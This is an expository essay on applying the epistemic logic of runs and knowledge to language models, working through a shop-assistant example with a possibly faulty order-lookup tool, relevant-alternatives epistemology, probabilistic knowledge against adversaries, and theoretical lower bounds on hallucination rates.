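# Specifying the space of possible runs for a language model: input distributions, adversaries and sampling

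## Runs, local states and knowledge

Epistemic logic deals with statements of the form "agent *a* knows that φ", where φ stands for some fact. Philosophers studied it first, with formal work going back at least to G. H. von Wright in the early 1950s. Jaakko Hintikka published the first book on the subject, *Knowledge and Belief*, in 1962. In epistemic logic, an agent knows a fact when the fact holds in every state of affairs that the agent's information leaves open. In the 1980s computer scientists applied this idea to distributed systems, in which computers work together by exchanging messages and each has only a partial view of the whole. Engineers in that field already said that a sender, once it has received an acknowledgement, knows that its packet arrived and can safely discard it. Halpern and Moses gave such remarks an exact meaning in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed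 Environment* (1990).

Their definition also fits a language model, a program that takes in a text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. People ask whether such a model knows what it asserts, for instance when they want to decide whether a false answer was a lie or a mistake. In the logic of knowledge, the answer depends both on the model and on which courses of events the modeller counts as possible. If the question involves degrees of confidence, it also depends on the probabilities of those courses of events. The modeller therefore has to specify which prompts can arrive, who writes them, how software turns the model's probabilities into text, and whether the model's tools can fail. None of the works that supply the definitions deals with language models, and applying the definitions to a conversation involves choices that the theory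 doesn't determine.

### States, runs and points

In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) assume that at any moment each agent is in some local state, which contains all the information the agent has access to. A poker player's local state might include the cards in hand, the bets so far and something about the other players' habits. Everything else relevant to the analysis is part of the environment. A global state describes the whole system at one instant as a list (sₑ, s₁, …, sₙ), where sₑ is the state of the environment and sᵢ is the local state of agent i.

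A run r is a function that assigns a global state r(m) to each time m = 0, 1, 2, ..., so it describes one possible complete history. If the activity stops, the run stays in its last state. The clock is not part of the system, and an agent can tell the time only if its local state contains it. A time step can be any unit that suits the analysis, such as a single bet in the poker game. A run together with a time, (r, m), is called a point, and facts are true or false at points. For example, "The parcel has left the warehouse" may be false at (r, 1) and true at (r, 5).

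The run space R is the set of runs that the modeller treats as possible. (The technical literature calls R a "system", a word also used for the actual machinery.) Fagin and colleagues require only that R contain at least one run, and they leave its contents to the designer or analyst. In their first example, a sender repeats one bit over a line that sometimes loses messages, until an acknowledgement comes back. Before they could write down the runs, they had to decide whether the sender's state should count the messages sent (they left the count out), what the environment should record (every sending), and what could go wrong (only lost messages). They describe finding a good representation as far more an art than a science.

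Knowledge then takes one clause. An agent cannot distinguish two points if its local state is the same at both. With a language model as the agent:

> Kφ is true at the point (r, m) of R if and only if φ is true at every point (r′, m′) of R where the model has the same local state as at (r, m).

The model knows φ at a given point if and only if φ holds at every point where the model has the same local state. These points can be in other runs or at other times in the same run.

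Because the clause mentions R, what an agent knows in a run depends on which other runs R contains. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, considers a run in which Alice sends Bob a message at time 1 and it reaches him at time 2. If R also contains runs in which messages get lost or arrive late, Alice does not know at time 2 that Bob has her message, because in one of those runs she is in the same state and he does not have it. If every message arrives in exactly one step in all the runs in R, she does know, even though the run itself is the same.

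### A conversation as a run

For example, a language model might answer customers' questions for an online shop. A customer asks whether an order has shipped, the model calls a tool that looks the order up, the tool returns a result, and the model replies. If the model is the only agent, a global state consists of the model's local state and the environment's state.

The environment part holds the state of the world (where the parcel is), the user (what they want and will type next), the tools (including any fault about to occur) and the random numbers used by the sampler, which picks each token using the model's next-token probabilities. The model part is the model's local state. For now, we take this to be the context, the text the model takes as input when it computes.

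At time 0 the parcel already has a location, and the context contains only the shop's instructions. By time 1 the customer has typed the question, which joins the context. By time 2 the model has produced the tool call one token at a time. For each token, the network computed probabilities, the sampler used a random number to pick the token, and the token joined the context. By time 3 the tool has returned a word, which also joins the context. That word is all the model receives about the parcel. By time 4 the model has replied, generating tokens in the same way. An analyst interested in single tokens would give each token its own tick.

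Putting the random numbers in the environment is a choice, and the older literature handles them in more than one way. Halpern and Moses count a randomized processor's coin tosses as part of its own history. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, treat the tosses as an extra input to a randomized algorithm, and under their semantics for K the agent does not know them. Halpern and Pucella's approach suits a language model better, because the context includes the chosen token but not the random number used to select it. Two different draws that select the same token therefore leave the model in the same local state.

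The user could likewise be modeled as a second agent with their own local state, rather than as part of the environment. This would be the right choice for studying what the user knows, or what the model knows about what the user knows.

Halpern and Moses compare two options for what a processor's local state records. If it records the complete history, the processor makes the finest possible distinctions and never forgets what it once knew. If it records only the current state, the processor can forget, because different pasts may lead to the same state. A language model's context resembles the complete history as long as it keeps every message. Once the software drops or summarises the early part of a long conversation, two conversations with different openings can end in the same context, which then no longer determines which of them took place.

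A modeller could instead take the local state to be the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes the context. With the weights fixed, and rounding effects aside, the context determines the activations, so they cannot distinguish points that have the same context. Whether they distinguish all points with different contexts is a separate mathematical question.

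### The shipped order

Suppose the tool returns one of two results, S for "shipped" or N for "not shipped", and the order's status does not change during the conversation. Consider 1,000 runs, each an alternative history of the same order. The context is identical in all of them up to the tool result. The runs differ in details that never appear in the context, such as which shelf the parcel was on.

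| Number of runs | Order | Tool result |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | shipped | S |
| 399 | not shipped | N |
| 1 | not shipped | S, through a tool error |

At time 2, before the result arrives, the model has the same local state in every run. The order has shipped in 600 runs and has not shipped in 400, so the model does not know whether it has shipped. When N arrives, 399 points remain that share the model's local state. The order has not shipped at any of them, so the model knows that the order has not shipped.

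If the modeller leaves out the error run, 600 points share the local state "S has arrived", and the order has shipped at all of them, so the model knows that it has shipped. If the modeller includes the error run, 601 points share that state and the order has not shipped at one of them, so the model does not know. This holds even in the 600 runs where the tool worked, because the model's local state there is the same as in the error run. For K, one error run has the same effect as 300. The counts matter only when the runs have probabilities.

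*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) describes a car driver in the same position. The car has a warning light for low brake fluid, and the light may be faulty. When the light is off, the driver cannot tell whether the car has enough fluid or the fluid is critically low and the light has failed.

### What kind of knowledge this is

An outside observer ascribes knowledge (K) to an agent. The definition requires nothing of the agent's internal workings, which is why Fagin and colleagues can find it useful to ascribe knowledge even to wires. Moses does the same for the switch of a bedside lamp. In the off position, the switch counts as knowing that the lamp is dark. If any run in R contains a burnt-out bulb, however, the switch in the on position does not know that the lamp is shining. Such an ascription describes the information a state carries, given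 R, and leaves open whether a model represents the fact anywhere or could state it if asked.

A processor therefore knows every fact that holds at all points in the run space. Halpern and Moses point out that this is true even of a processor that has the same view at every point. If Paris is the capital of France in every run, a language model knows that it is, and so does an untrained network with random weights. People who say that a model "knows" the capital of France usually mean, roughly, that it stored the fact during training and can produce it when asked, which K does not capture.

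An agent that knows something in this sense also knows all of its logical consequences. Suppose that at S, with the error run left out, the model also knows that no shipped order can be cancelled. Then, even if its next message offers the customer a cancellation, it knows that this order cannot be cancelled. An agent also knows every logical truth. If a user pastes in a number several hundred digits long, the product of two large primes, the factors are the same at every point, so by the clause the model knows them, although no practical computation may be able to find them. Hintikka named this the problem of logical omniscience. Halpern and Pucella observe that changing which points an agent regards as possible does not solve it, because the agent still knows every logical truth and all the consequences of what it knows. One of several answers in the literature is algorithmic knowledge,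 on which an agent explicitly knows a fact only if a procedure it is equipped with outputs "Yes" when run on that fact.

The clause also implies that if the model knows φ, it knows that it knows φ, and if it does not know φ, it knows that it does not. So if the error run is included, a model that has just read S knows that it does not know whether the order has shipped. It may still reply "Yes, your order is on its way" without expressing any doubt. That reply is evidence about what the network computes, which K does not describe.

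This notion of knowledge constrains action, even though it is detached from computation. Moses considers a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with enough credit. The rule does not mention knowledge, yet the machine can obey it only by paying when it *knows* that the customer has credit. If it paid without knowing, then at some other point of R it would be in the same local state while the customer had no credit, and it would pay there too, breaking the rule. This argument assumes that the machine's action depends only on its local state. Suppose similarly that the shop requires the assistant to confirm shipment only for orders that have shipped, and that the reply depends only on the context. If R contains the error run, the assistant cannot confirm on reading S without breaking the rule, however capable the network is, because it would also confirm in the error run. (When the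 sampler draws at random, the context no longer fixes the reply, and the argument does not apply as it stands.) K therefore limits what any model with that information could reliably do, which is a good reason to keep it even though it differs from the everyday meaning of "know".

Finally, a model can know only what is true. The model's actual point is always among the points with the same local state, so if φ holds at all of them, it holds at the actual one. Logicians treat this as the property that separates knowledge from belief. But the guarantee covers only the points of R. Suppose an analyst leaves out the error run and declares that a model reading S knows the order has shipped. If the tool then fails and the order does not ship, the analyst's claim about the real model is false. The clause still holds, because what happened is not a run in R, and the analyst's mistake was in the choice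 of runs.

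## Which runs are included, and what is then known

When an analyst removes runs from a run space, the agents keep whatever they knew about the world and may come to know more. Adding runs can take away some of this knowledge but cannot add to it. The error run in the shipped-order example is one case of this. The general result has a short proof, and its exceptions matter for claims about what a model doesn't know.

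### Removing runs

Let R′ be the set left after removing some runs from R, and let (r, m) be a point whose run r is in R′. Let φ be a fact about the world, such as "the order has shipped", whose truth at a point does not depend on which other runs exist. If the model knows φ at (r, m) in R, then φ holds at every point of R where the model has the same local state as at (r, m). Every point of R′ is also a point of R, so φ holds at every point of R′ with that local state, and the model still knows φ at (r, m) in R′.

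A fact φ that is known after runs are removed from R may not have been known before, because the removed runs may have been the only ones in which φ was false. Moses describes a network of four agents, each of which starts with a number. Agent 1 has to print the largest. Agent 2 reports that its own number is 100. If R contains runs in which Agent 3 holds 150, Agent 1 does not know that 100 is the maximum. If no run in R contains a number above 100, Agent 1 knows that 100 is the maximum as soon as it reads Agent 2's message. Even if Agent 1 has all four numbers, it may not know the maximum, because R may contain runs in which the network has a fifth agent.

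The agents' own rules also limit the runs. Suppose that, starting from the far end, each agent passes on the larger of its own number and the one it has received. Agent 1 can then infer from a single message with the number 100 that no agent beyond it has a larger number. Similarly, how much a model learns from a tool's answer depends on the conditions under which the tool gives it.

The proof extends to statements about one agent's knowledge of another's knowledge, such as "the model knows that the customer knows that the order has shipped". *Positive Announcements* (van Ditmarsch, French and Hales, 2018) defines a positive formula, roughly, as one that combines plain facts and negated plain facts using only "and", "or" and "knows", so that no claim about knowledge is negated. A positive formula that is true at a remaining point stays true there, because plain facts do not change, joining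 formulas that stay true with "and" or "or" gives another that stays true, and the argument above covers each "knows". *A categorical and logical framework for iterated protocols* (2025) contains a similar theorem that also covers common knowledge and distributed knowledge, which is what a group would know if its members pooled their information. Conversely, according to a theorem quoted in *Characterizing Successful Formulas* (2012), a formula stays true under every such restriction, across relational models in general, only if it is equivalent to a positive one.

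### Ignorance and nested claims

Ignorance carries over from a smaller set of runs R′ to any larger set R that contains it. If the model does not know φ in R′, then R′ contains a point with the same local state where φ is false. That point is also in R, so the model does not know φ in R either. One suitable run is therefore enough to establish ignorance. Someone who claims that the model knows φ has to justify leaving out every run that would be a counterexample.

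In practice, ignorance can still be harder to verify than knowledge. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues call the absence of knowledge fragile, because an observer who asserts it must assume that no private message has reached the agent. In the shop example, the claim that the model does not know the order's status at time 2 holds only if the context contains no other clue. If the customer has pasted in a courier's dispatch notice, the model's local state is different, and the run meant as the counterexample no longer matches it.

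Some nested claims can change in either direction. Treat the customer as a second agent who has not yet seen the model's reply, and suppose for the moment that the tool never fails. R contains three runs:

| Run | Order | Dispatch email to the customer | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shipped | no | S |
| 2 | not shipped | no | N |
| 3 | shipped | yes | S |

In run 1, the claim "the model knows that the customer does not know that the order has shipped" is false when R contains all three runs. The model has read S and cannot tell run 1 from run 3, where the customer does know. If the analyst removes run 3, the claim becomes true, because run 1 is the only run left in which the model reads S, and the customer there cannot rule out run 2. If the analyst then removes run 2 as well, the claim becomes false again, because only run 1 is left and the customer therefore knows that the order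 has shipped.

A simpler exception is what logicians call a Moore sentence, "p, and you do not know that p". For example, the assistant might write, "Your order has shipped and you don't know it yet." This can be true when the customer opens the message. But if the customer accepts it as certain, they rule out every possibility in which the order has not shipped. They then know that it has shipped, which makes the sentence false.

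The monotonicity argument also assumes that the remaining runs do not change, which may not hold when agents act on what they know. Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus (2023), in *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs*, study programs that contain tests such as "if agent *a* knows that x is not 1". In one example, x starts at 0 and the agent cannot observe it, so the agent knows only what holds in every reachable state. The program lets the agent set x to 3 if it knows that x is not 1, and set x to 1 if it knows that x is not 3. If the reachable values are 0 and 3, the agent knows that x is not 1, so it can set x to 3. If they are 0 and 1, the agent knows that x is not 3, so it can set x to 1. The program is therefore consistent with two different run spaces and does not determine which one applies.

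An instruction like "confirm shipment if and only if you know that the order has shipped" has this form if an analyst uses it to work out which runs can occur. Removing the tool-error run could then allow replies that did not occur before. The problem does not arise for a trained network whose behaviour the analyst takes as given, because its weights and the context fix its next-token probabilities without reference to K.

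### Facts that hold in every run

The model knows any fact that is true in every run, as with the capital of France. This makes knowledge trivial if the tester fixes the weights and the world and varies only the prompts and the sampler's random numbers, which might seem a natural run space for testing a language model. Every true statement about the world is then true in every run, so the model "knows" all of them, including the birthday of someone no training document mentions. If the order has shipped, the model knows that at time 0, before anyone has asked about it, and still knows it if the tool later returns N by mistake.

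To avoid this, the world must vary across runs, at least in the respects that the question concerns. One option is to start every run after training has finished, so that the weights and all earlier facts are the same in every run and only later events differ. This suits the shop example, because the customer placed the order long after training and the question is what the model learns from the tool. It does not suit questions about what the model learned in training, because every earlier fact is still trivially known.

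If the analyst lets older facts vary while keeping the weights fixed, R will contain runs in which Lyon is the capital of France but the model's weights were trained on texts that name Paris. Oddly, the model would then not know that Paris is the capital, however reliably it gave that answer. In the extreme case where R pairs every prompt with every world, the prompts carry no information about the world either.

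### Training as part of the run

The other option is to include training in the run. A run then begins with a state of the world. People write texts about that world, a developer trains a network on those texts, and the conversation follows. Different worlds lead to different texts, which may lead to different weights. None of the sources for the logic describes such a run for a language model, but their definitions allow it.

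The analyst now has to decide whether the weights belong to the local state, which matters only if the weights differ between runs. For example, 365 runs might differ only in a town clerk's birthday (ignoring leap years), the one obituary that mentions the date, and whatever follows from it. In each run, a user asks the model for the clerk's birthday.

If the local state is the context alone, it is the same in all 365 runs, and the model does not know the birthday. This would be true even if the date had appeared in 10,000 training documents, so training could add nothing to what the model knows. If the local state also includes the weights, and training on the 365 different sets of texts produces 365 different sets of weights, then the local state differs between runs and the model knows the birthday in every run. If a filter removes the obituary before training and everything else is equal,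 all 365 runs end with the same weights, and the model does not know the birthday.

The problem of the error run returns if R also contains runs in which the obituary misprints the date of birth. A run in which the clerk was born on 3 May and the obituary gives that date may then lead to the same texts and weights as a run in which the clerk was born on 4 May but the obituary gives 3 May. If so, the model does not know the birthday at that point in either run. With a realistic range of errors in R, it would know very little of what it learned from a single document.

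There is a good case for counting the weights as part of the local state. Moses gives the rule of thumb that a local state should contain the local information the agent may use in deciding what to do, and a model's weights shape every reply. But two sets of weights then count as different even if they differ only in one digit that never affects an answer. K therefore measures what someone could in principle work out about the world from the weights, the context and a full description of R. The model might answer the birthday question wrongly every time and still know the date in this sense. If the texts and random numbers used in training determine the weights, then two worlds that produce the same texts and numbers also produce the same weights, and nobody could tell those worlds apart from the weights alone.

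### A lower bound on false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it. The paper's explanation of such errors, like an earlier one by Kalai and Vempala, relies on letting the world and the training data vary together. Neither explanation uses the logic of knowledge, but both assign probabilities to much the same kind of run.

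Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, begin with a large finite set of "factoids", plausible pieces of information that may be true or false. A world, represented by a probability distribution over documents, is chosen at random, and n training documents are then drawn independently from that distribution. Each document contains at most one factoid, and any factoid it contains is true. A learning algorithm takes the documents and returns a language model, which generates text without a prompt. Let p be the distribution of factoids in the world's documents and g their distribution in the model's output. If H is the set of false factoids, g(H) is the rate at which the model produces them.

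The result depends on two assumptions about the worlds. True factoids must be rare, numbering at most e⁻ˢ times the false ones for some number s. The factoids must also be "regular", meaning that, given the training data, all factoids absent from it have the same chance of being true and the same expected probability of appearing in future documents. Together these assumptions imply that each unseen factoid has at most an e⁻ˢ chance of being true. If s is positive and the training documents serve as the local state, the learner does not know any unseen factoid to be true.

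A model that doesn't know every fact can still avoid false statements by repeating only facts it has seen, so Kalai and Vempala's argument also uses calibration. They group together all the factoids to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if, within each group, that probability equals the average probability under p. Miscalibration, written Mis(g, p), is the distance between g and the distribution obtained by averaging p within groups. The theorem itself uses coarser groups, which collect factoids of similar probability. A model that only repeats facts from its training data gives unseen facts probability zero. If 20% of future documents will contain facts not in the training data, such a model is miscalibrated by at least 0.2.

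The share of unseen facts is itself unknown, but a method due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates it from the facts that occur exactly once in the data. Let MF be the number of such facts divided by n. Then for any learning algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ over worlds and training sets,

> g(H) ≥ MF − Mis(g, p) − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

Suppose a training set has a million documents, 200,000 of which contain a fact found in no other, and there are at least 100,000 false factoids for every true one. With δ = 0.01, the last two terms are about 0.003 and 0.006. Then, with probability at least 99% over the draw of a world and a training set, a perfectly calibrated model produces a falsehood in at least 19% of its outputs.

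The bound depends heavily on the regularity assumption. If unseen factoids are equally likely to be true but may differ in how often people mention them, Kalai and Vempala obtain only a weaker bound, in which the third term is n times as large. In the example, that term would be 3,000, making the bound uninformative. *Innovation* (2026) makes the same point and distinguishes the conclusion that a calibrated model must produce some falsehoods from the conclusion that it produces them at about the rate of unseen facts. The terms are also hard to measure. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) points out that miscalibration depends on the true distribution p, which people often cannot observe in real applications.

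Kalai and colleagues add prompts and the answer "I don't know". For each prompt, chance picks one correct answer uniformly from a set of possible answers, independently of all the other prompts. Each of the N training examples contains a prompt with either its correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate sr is the number of prompts that occur exactly once with a real answer, divided by N. With probability at least 99% over the correct answers and the training examples, the model's error rate satisfies

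> err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − c.

E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has, which is 364 for birthdays. The calibration gap c is the difference between how often the model and the training distribution yield a response to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. If sr is 0.2, N is 100 million and c is zero, the bound is about 0.18. The bound is close to the best possible, since Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is, with the same probability, at most slightly above sr.

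Both theorems hold for any algorithm only because the world varies. If the list of birthdays were fixed, an algorithm could ignore its training data and print the right dates. It would make no errors in that world but would almost always be wrong about the unseen birthdays in others. In a run space with a fixed world, a model counts as having knowledge for much the same reason, since its answers are compared with only that world.

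The theorems concern arbitrary facts, which *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) restates as facts that a learner must observe, in contrast to systematic facts, which follow from rules. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for falsehoods about sums, which are systematic. In the logic of knowledge, every model trivially knows all sums. The theorems also don't make errors inevitable for a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a database of questions and answers that otherwise outputs "I don't know" need never err, though it would not be calibrated. Such a database doesn't know the unseen birthdays either, so a model can avoid false statements about a fact without knowing it.

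### Leaving out far-fetched runs

If the set of runs R contains every conceivable failure, an agent knows almost nothing about the world outside its local state. People normally use the word "know" less strictly, and philosophers have given reasons for leaving out remote possibilities. Those reasons need to be good, because leaving out runs can only add to what an agent knows about the world.

Fred Dretske, in *Epistemic Operators* (1970), imagines a zoo visitor who sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras" but has not checked whether they are cleverly painted mules. Dretske holds that the visitor can still know they are zebras, because knowledge requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives. An alternative is relevant if it might have occurred in the existing circumstances had the actual state of affairs not occurred. For the shop, the relevant alternatives are what the tool might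 have returned if the order had not shipped. In the table of 1,000 runs, it returns N in 399 of the 400 such cases. It is unclear whether the remaining case counts as something that might have happened, and Dretske's test has no numerical threshold for deciding.

The best-known objection concerns logical consequences. Dretske accepts that the visitor knows the animals are zebras but does not know that they are not painted mules, although the second fact follows from the first. Keith DeRose later called such combinations "abominable conjunctions". They cannot arise under the clause for K, which uses a single R for every fact. If R contains no tool errors, a model that reads S knows both that the order has shipped and that the tool has not failed. Gail Stine defended the relevant-alternatives view in 1976 by accepting this result. She kept the set of alternatives fixed within a conversation,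 so the visitor does know that the animals are not painted mules and needs no evidence for it. Her version, unlike Dretske's, fits a run space. It is uncomfortable when someone wants to know whether the tool is working, because R must then include the error runs, and the model no longer knows that the order has shipped.

David Lewis, in *Elusive Knowledge* (1996), gives rules for what may be left out. On his account, a person knows P if P holds in every possibility that their evidence leaves open, except those that "we", the people talking about the case, are properly ignoring. Evidence leaves a possibility open when the person's experience and memory would be just the same in it, which closely resembles sameness of local state. Under several of the rules, we may not ignore what is actually the case for the person, what the person believes or ought to believe, or any possibility that saliently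 resembles another one these rules protect. Other rules permit us to assume that perception, memory and testimony are working, that samples are representative and that the best explanation is true, and to ignore what people around us commonly ignore. Finally, any possibility we are attending to does not count as ignored.

The permission to rely on testimony, applied to the tool, seems to let the analyst ignore the error run, at least while the tool is working. The analyst may not ignore it in the error run itself, because there the failure is actual. In the 600 good runs the model therefore knows that the order has shipped, and in the error run it does not, although its local state is the same throughout. Whatever the model knows in Lewis's sense is still true, but whether it knows something no longer depends only on its local state and a fixed R. In the error run the model also does not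 know that it lacks this knowledge, which cannot happen under the ordinary clause.

Critics object most often to the rule of attention, because it seems to let anyone destroy knowledge by mentioning an outlandish possibility. If a customer asked "But what if your system is wrong?", it would become false to say that the model knows, even though the model, the tool and the parcel had not changed. Lewis accepts that knowledge is elusive in this way. On his view, the question changes which possibilities the word "knows" covers in the conversation, and an earlier claim to knowledge may have been true when it was made. Michael Blome-Tillmann's *Knowledge and Presuppositions* (2009) weakens the rule so that speakers may mention a possibility and still ignore it, as long as they keep assuming that it is not the case. An analyst who writes R down in advance does something similar, and can discuss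 tool errors without including them in R. The analyst still has to justify leaving them out, because a convenient choice of R could produce almost any verdict.

Yoram Moses and Yoav Shoham, in *Belief as Defeasible Knowledge* (1993), keep the remote runs in R and attach an assumption to the claim. In their basic definition, an agent believes φ relative to an assumption α if it knows that α implies φ, or K(α → φ). Let α be "the tool is working correctly". The model has read S at 601 points. The order has shipped at 600 of them, and α is false at the other. So "if the tool is working correctly, the order has shipped" is true at all 601. The model therefore believes, relative to α, that the order has shipped, but does not know that it has. In the error run this belief is false. For a question about the order, this gives the same verdict as removing the error run, but the run stays in R, so the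 analyst can still ask what happens if the assumption fails.

Under the basic definition, an agent that knows the assumption is false believes everything. If the tool sends a fault notice, α is false at every point with the new local state, so α → φ is true there for any φ, and the model believes φ. Moses and Shoham consider variants that avoid this. In one, an agent that knows α is false believes only what it knows. A more basic objection is that the definition places no limit on α. Relative to the assumption that the order has shipped, the model believes that the order has shipped, whatever its context contains. A defender can reply that the analyst must name one assumption and use it for every fact and every point. The disagreement is then about whether it is reasonable to rely on the tool, which evidence about the tool can help settle.

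An analyst can rank the possibilities by plausibility instead of choosing one assumption, and say that an agent believes what holds in the most plausible ones. After a fault notice, the agent falls back on the next most plausible possibilities. Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, show a limit of this approach. Alice believes that she locked her office, and Bob tells her that the door *might* be open. She should be able to suspend judgement without forming any new belief about the facts, but they argue that plausibility rankings cannot represent the effect of such a public, hedged announcement. In their own model, the announcement adds to the possibilities that Alice's beliefs leave open. K with a fixed R does not allow such additions for a language model whose context keeps every message. If a customer writes that the tracker might be wrong,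 the remark can rule out more runs, but it cannot restore a run that the earlier context excluded or add one that the analyst left out of R.

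## Choice and chance: the first adversary

A single error run removes knowledge as surely as 300 do, so an analyst needs probabilities to distinguish a rarely faulty tool from an often faulty one. Halpern and Tuttle (1993), in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, explain why it usually fails to take the simplest approach and put one distribution on the whole run space R, which would give every fact a definite probability. Some differences between runs come from chance events with known probabilities, such as coin tosses. Others come from choices, such as which input somebody gives to a program, and the analyst may have no grounds for assigning probabilities to those.

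### A bit, a coin and a prime number

In Halpern and Tuttle's example, an agent receives an input bit and then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 if the bit is 0 and 2/3 if it is 1. The example gives no probabilities for the bit itself, so the overall probability of heads depends on what an analyst assumes about it. Assuming that the two inputs are equally likely gives ½ × ½ + ½ × ⅔ = 7/12, while assuming that the bit is 1 nine times out of ten gives 0.65.

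The same difficulty arises with randomized algorithms, such as Michael Rabin's test for whether a number is prime. A prime always passes, while a composite number, which is a product of smaller ones, passes a single round with probability at most 1/4 and ten independent rounds with probability below one in a million. In the talk summary *Knowledge and Probability in Distributed Systems*, Halpern points out that a proof of correctness should show that the algorithm is right with high probability on every input, where the probability comes only from the algorithm's own coin tosses. The proof should not assume any probability that the input will be, say, 127,531.

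Calling a number that has passed ten rounds "probably prime" goes beyond the proof, which gives no probability that the number is prime. The number 127,531 is 73 × 1,747, so it is composite in every run, including the rare ones in which it passes. A probability that the input is prime would require a distribution over inputs, and could depend heavily on which distribution is chosen. If only one input in a million were prime, and composite numbers passed as often as the bound allows, about half of the numbers that passed would be composite.

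### One tree for each adversary

Halpern and Tuttle's solution is to hold the choices fixed. They call whatever makes the choices an adversary, although it need not be hostile or even a person. This first adversary settles everything that has no probability, such as the input bit, or who writes a prompt and what it says. (Their two other kinds of adversary, an opponent in a bet and whatever picks the moment of assessment, matter only once the first is fixed.)

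Once the first adversary is fixed, only chance determines which run occurs, and the possible runs form a computation tree. Each node is a global state, and each branch leads to a possible next state and has a probability. The probabilities of the branches leaving a node add up to 1. A run is a path through the tree, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the path. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) defines this formally for finite trees and adds a root above the initial states so that the starting state can also be random.

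Each value of the bit gives one tree of coin outcomes. In the tree for bit 0, heads and tails each have probability 1/2. In the tree for bit 1, heads has probability 2/3 and tails has probability 1/3. Each tree is a complete probability space, and the analyst assigns no probability to the trees themselves.

An adversary may also make choices later in a run. To fix such an adversary, the analyst specifies a complete rule for what it does at each decision, given what has happened so far. If a customer can receive either of two replies and answer each with either of two messages, there are four rules, and each produces its own tree. Halpern and O'Neill (2018), in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, cite earlier arguments by Rabin and by Vardi that one can reduce any mixture of choices, random steps and deterministic steps to a single choice at the start, followed only by random or deterministic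 steps.

In the shop example, suppose the analyst treats both shipping and tool errors as chance. The sampler's random draws are also chance, but they do not affect what the tool returns. The order has shipped with probability 0.6, in which case the tool returns S. With probability 0.4 it has not shipped, and the tool returns N with probability 399/400 and S, by mistake, with probability 1/400. Multiplying the probabilities along each path of the tree gives 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, the same proportions as in the table of 1,000 runs.

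### Knowledge to degree α

Suppose the model is in local state s at time m. Within a tree T, the probability of φ given s, written P_T(φ | s), is the total probability of the runs that pass through s at time m with φ true, divided by the total probability of all runs that pass through s at time m. This calculation assumes a synchronous system, in which the local state reveals the time. (It is also only one way to assign probabilities during a run, and whether it is the right one depends on the opponent in the bet.) Knowledge to degree α then requires the probability to be high enough in every tree that the model cannot rule out:

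> K^α φ is true at (r, m) if and only if P_T(φ | s) ≥ α for every tree T in which the model can be in local state s at time m.

The highest degree to which the model knows φ is therefore the minimum of P_T(φ | s) over those trees. *An Epistemic Foundation for Authentication Logics* (Halpern, van der Meyden and Pucella, 2017) uses the same idea to analyse security protocols, but there α is the permitted error, so the probability must be at least 1 − α.

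An observer who has seen neither the bit nor the coin knows to degree 1/2 that the coin landed heads and to degree 1/3 that it landed tails. The degrees do not add up to 1 because each is a minimum across the trees, and the two minimums come from different trees. A degree is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability, so a low degree for one outcome does not imply a high degree for the other.

When the model reads S, the degree to which it knows that the order has shipped depends on what the analyst treats as a choice:

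| What the analyst treats as a choice | Trees the model considers possible at S | Probability of "shipped" in each | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | honest tool | 600/601 | about 0.998 |
| whether a forger controls the tool | honest tool; forger | 600/601; 0.6 | 0.6 |
| whether the order ships (honest tool) | shipped; not shipped | 1; 0 | 0 |

An honest tool errs only by accident, at the rate given above. A forger makes the tool return S whether or not the order has shipped. In the forger's tree, S is therefore no evidence of shipment, and the probability that the order has shipped stays at 0.6, as it was before the call. Since the model cannot tell which tree it is in, it knows only to degree 0.6 that the order has shipped.

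Adding a possible adversary can never raise the degree to which the model knows a fact about the world, because that degree is the minimum across adversaries. This resembles the earlier result that adding runs cannot add to what a model knows. But removing individual runs from a tree can raise or lower the degree. With the 1,000 runs weighted equally, deleting the error run raises the degree with an honest tool from 600/601 to 1. Deleting 300 of the runs in which the order shipped instead lowers it to 300/301.

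### Treating too much as choice

In the last row of the table, the analyst treats shipping itself as a choice. In the tree where the order does not ship, S can arrive only by mistake, but that possibility means the model cannot rule the tree out. The probability that the order has shipped is 0 in that tree, so the minimum is 0, even if the tool makes only one mistake in a billion. The degree is also 0 before the tool returns anything, so it does not reflect what the model learns from reading S.

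Zamir and Moses describe a similar case with lost messages instead of tool errors. Alice has a flag set to 0 or 1. If it is 1, she sends Bob two messages, each lost independently with probability 0.1, and later she fires. If it is 0, she sends nothing and never fires. If Bob receives no message and the flag was equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probability that Alice fires is 0.01/1.01, just under 1%. Zamir and Moses observe that if the flag was a choice, Bob cannot assign a probability to her firing. She certainly fires in the tree where the flag is 1 and certainly does not in the tree where it is 0. Bob therefore knows to degree 0 that she fires and to degree 0 that she does not, even though receiving no message is a hundred times as likely when the flag is 0.

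That factor of a hundred does not require a prior, which is a probability assigned before the observation. Halpern and O'Neill connect it with evidence in hypothesis testing, treating each possible initial choice as a hypothesis. Their example is a coin that is either fair or double-headed. A thousand heads in a row have probability 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ if the coin is fair and 1 if it is double-headed, so they are very strong evidence that it is double-headed. But calculating the probability that it is double-headed requires a prior.

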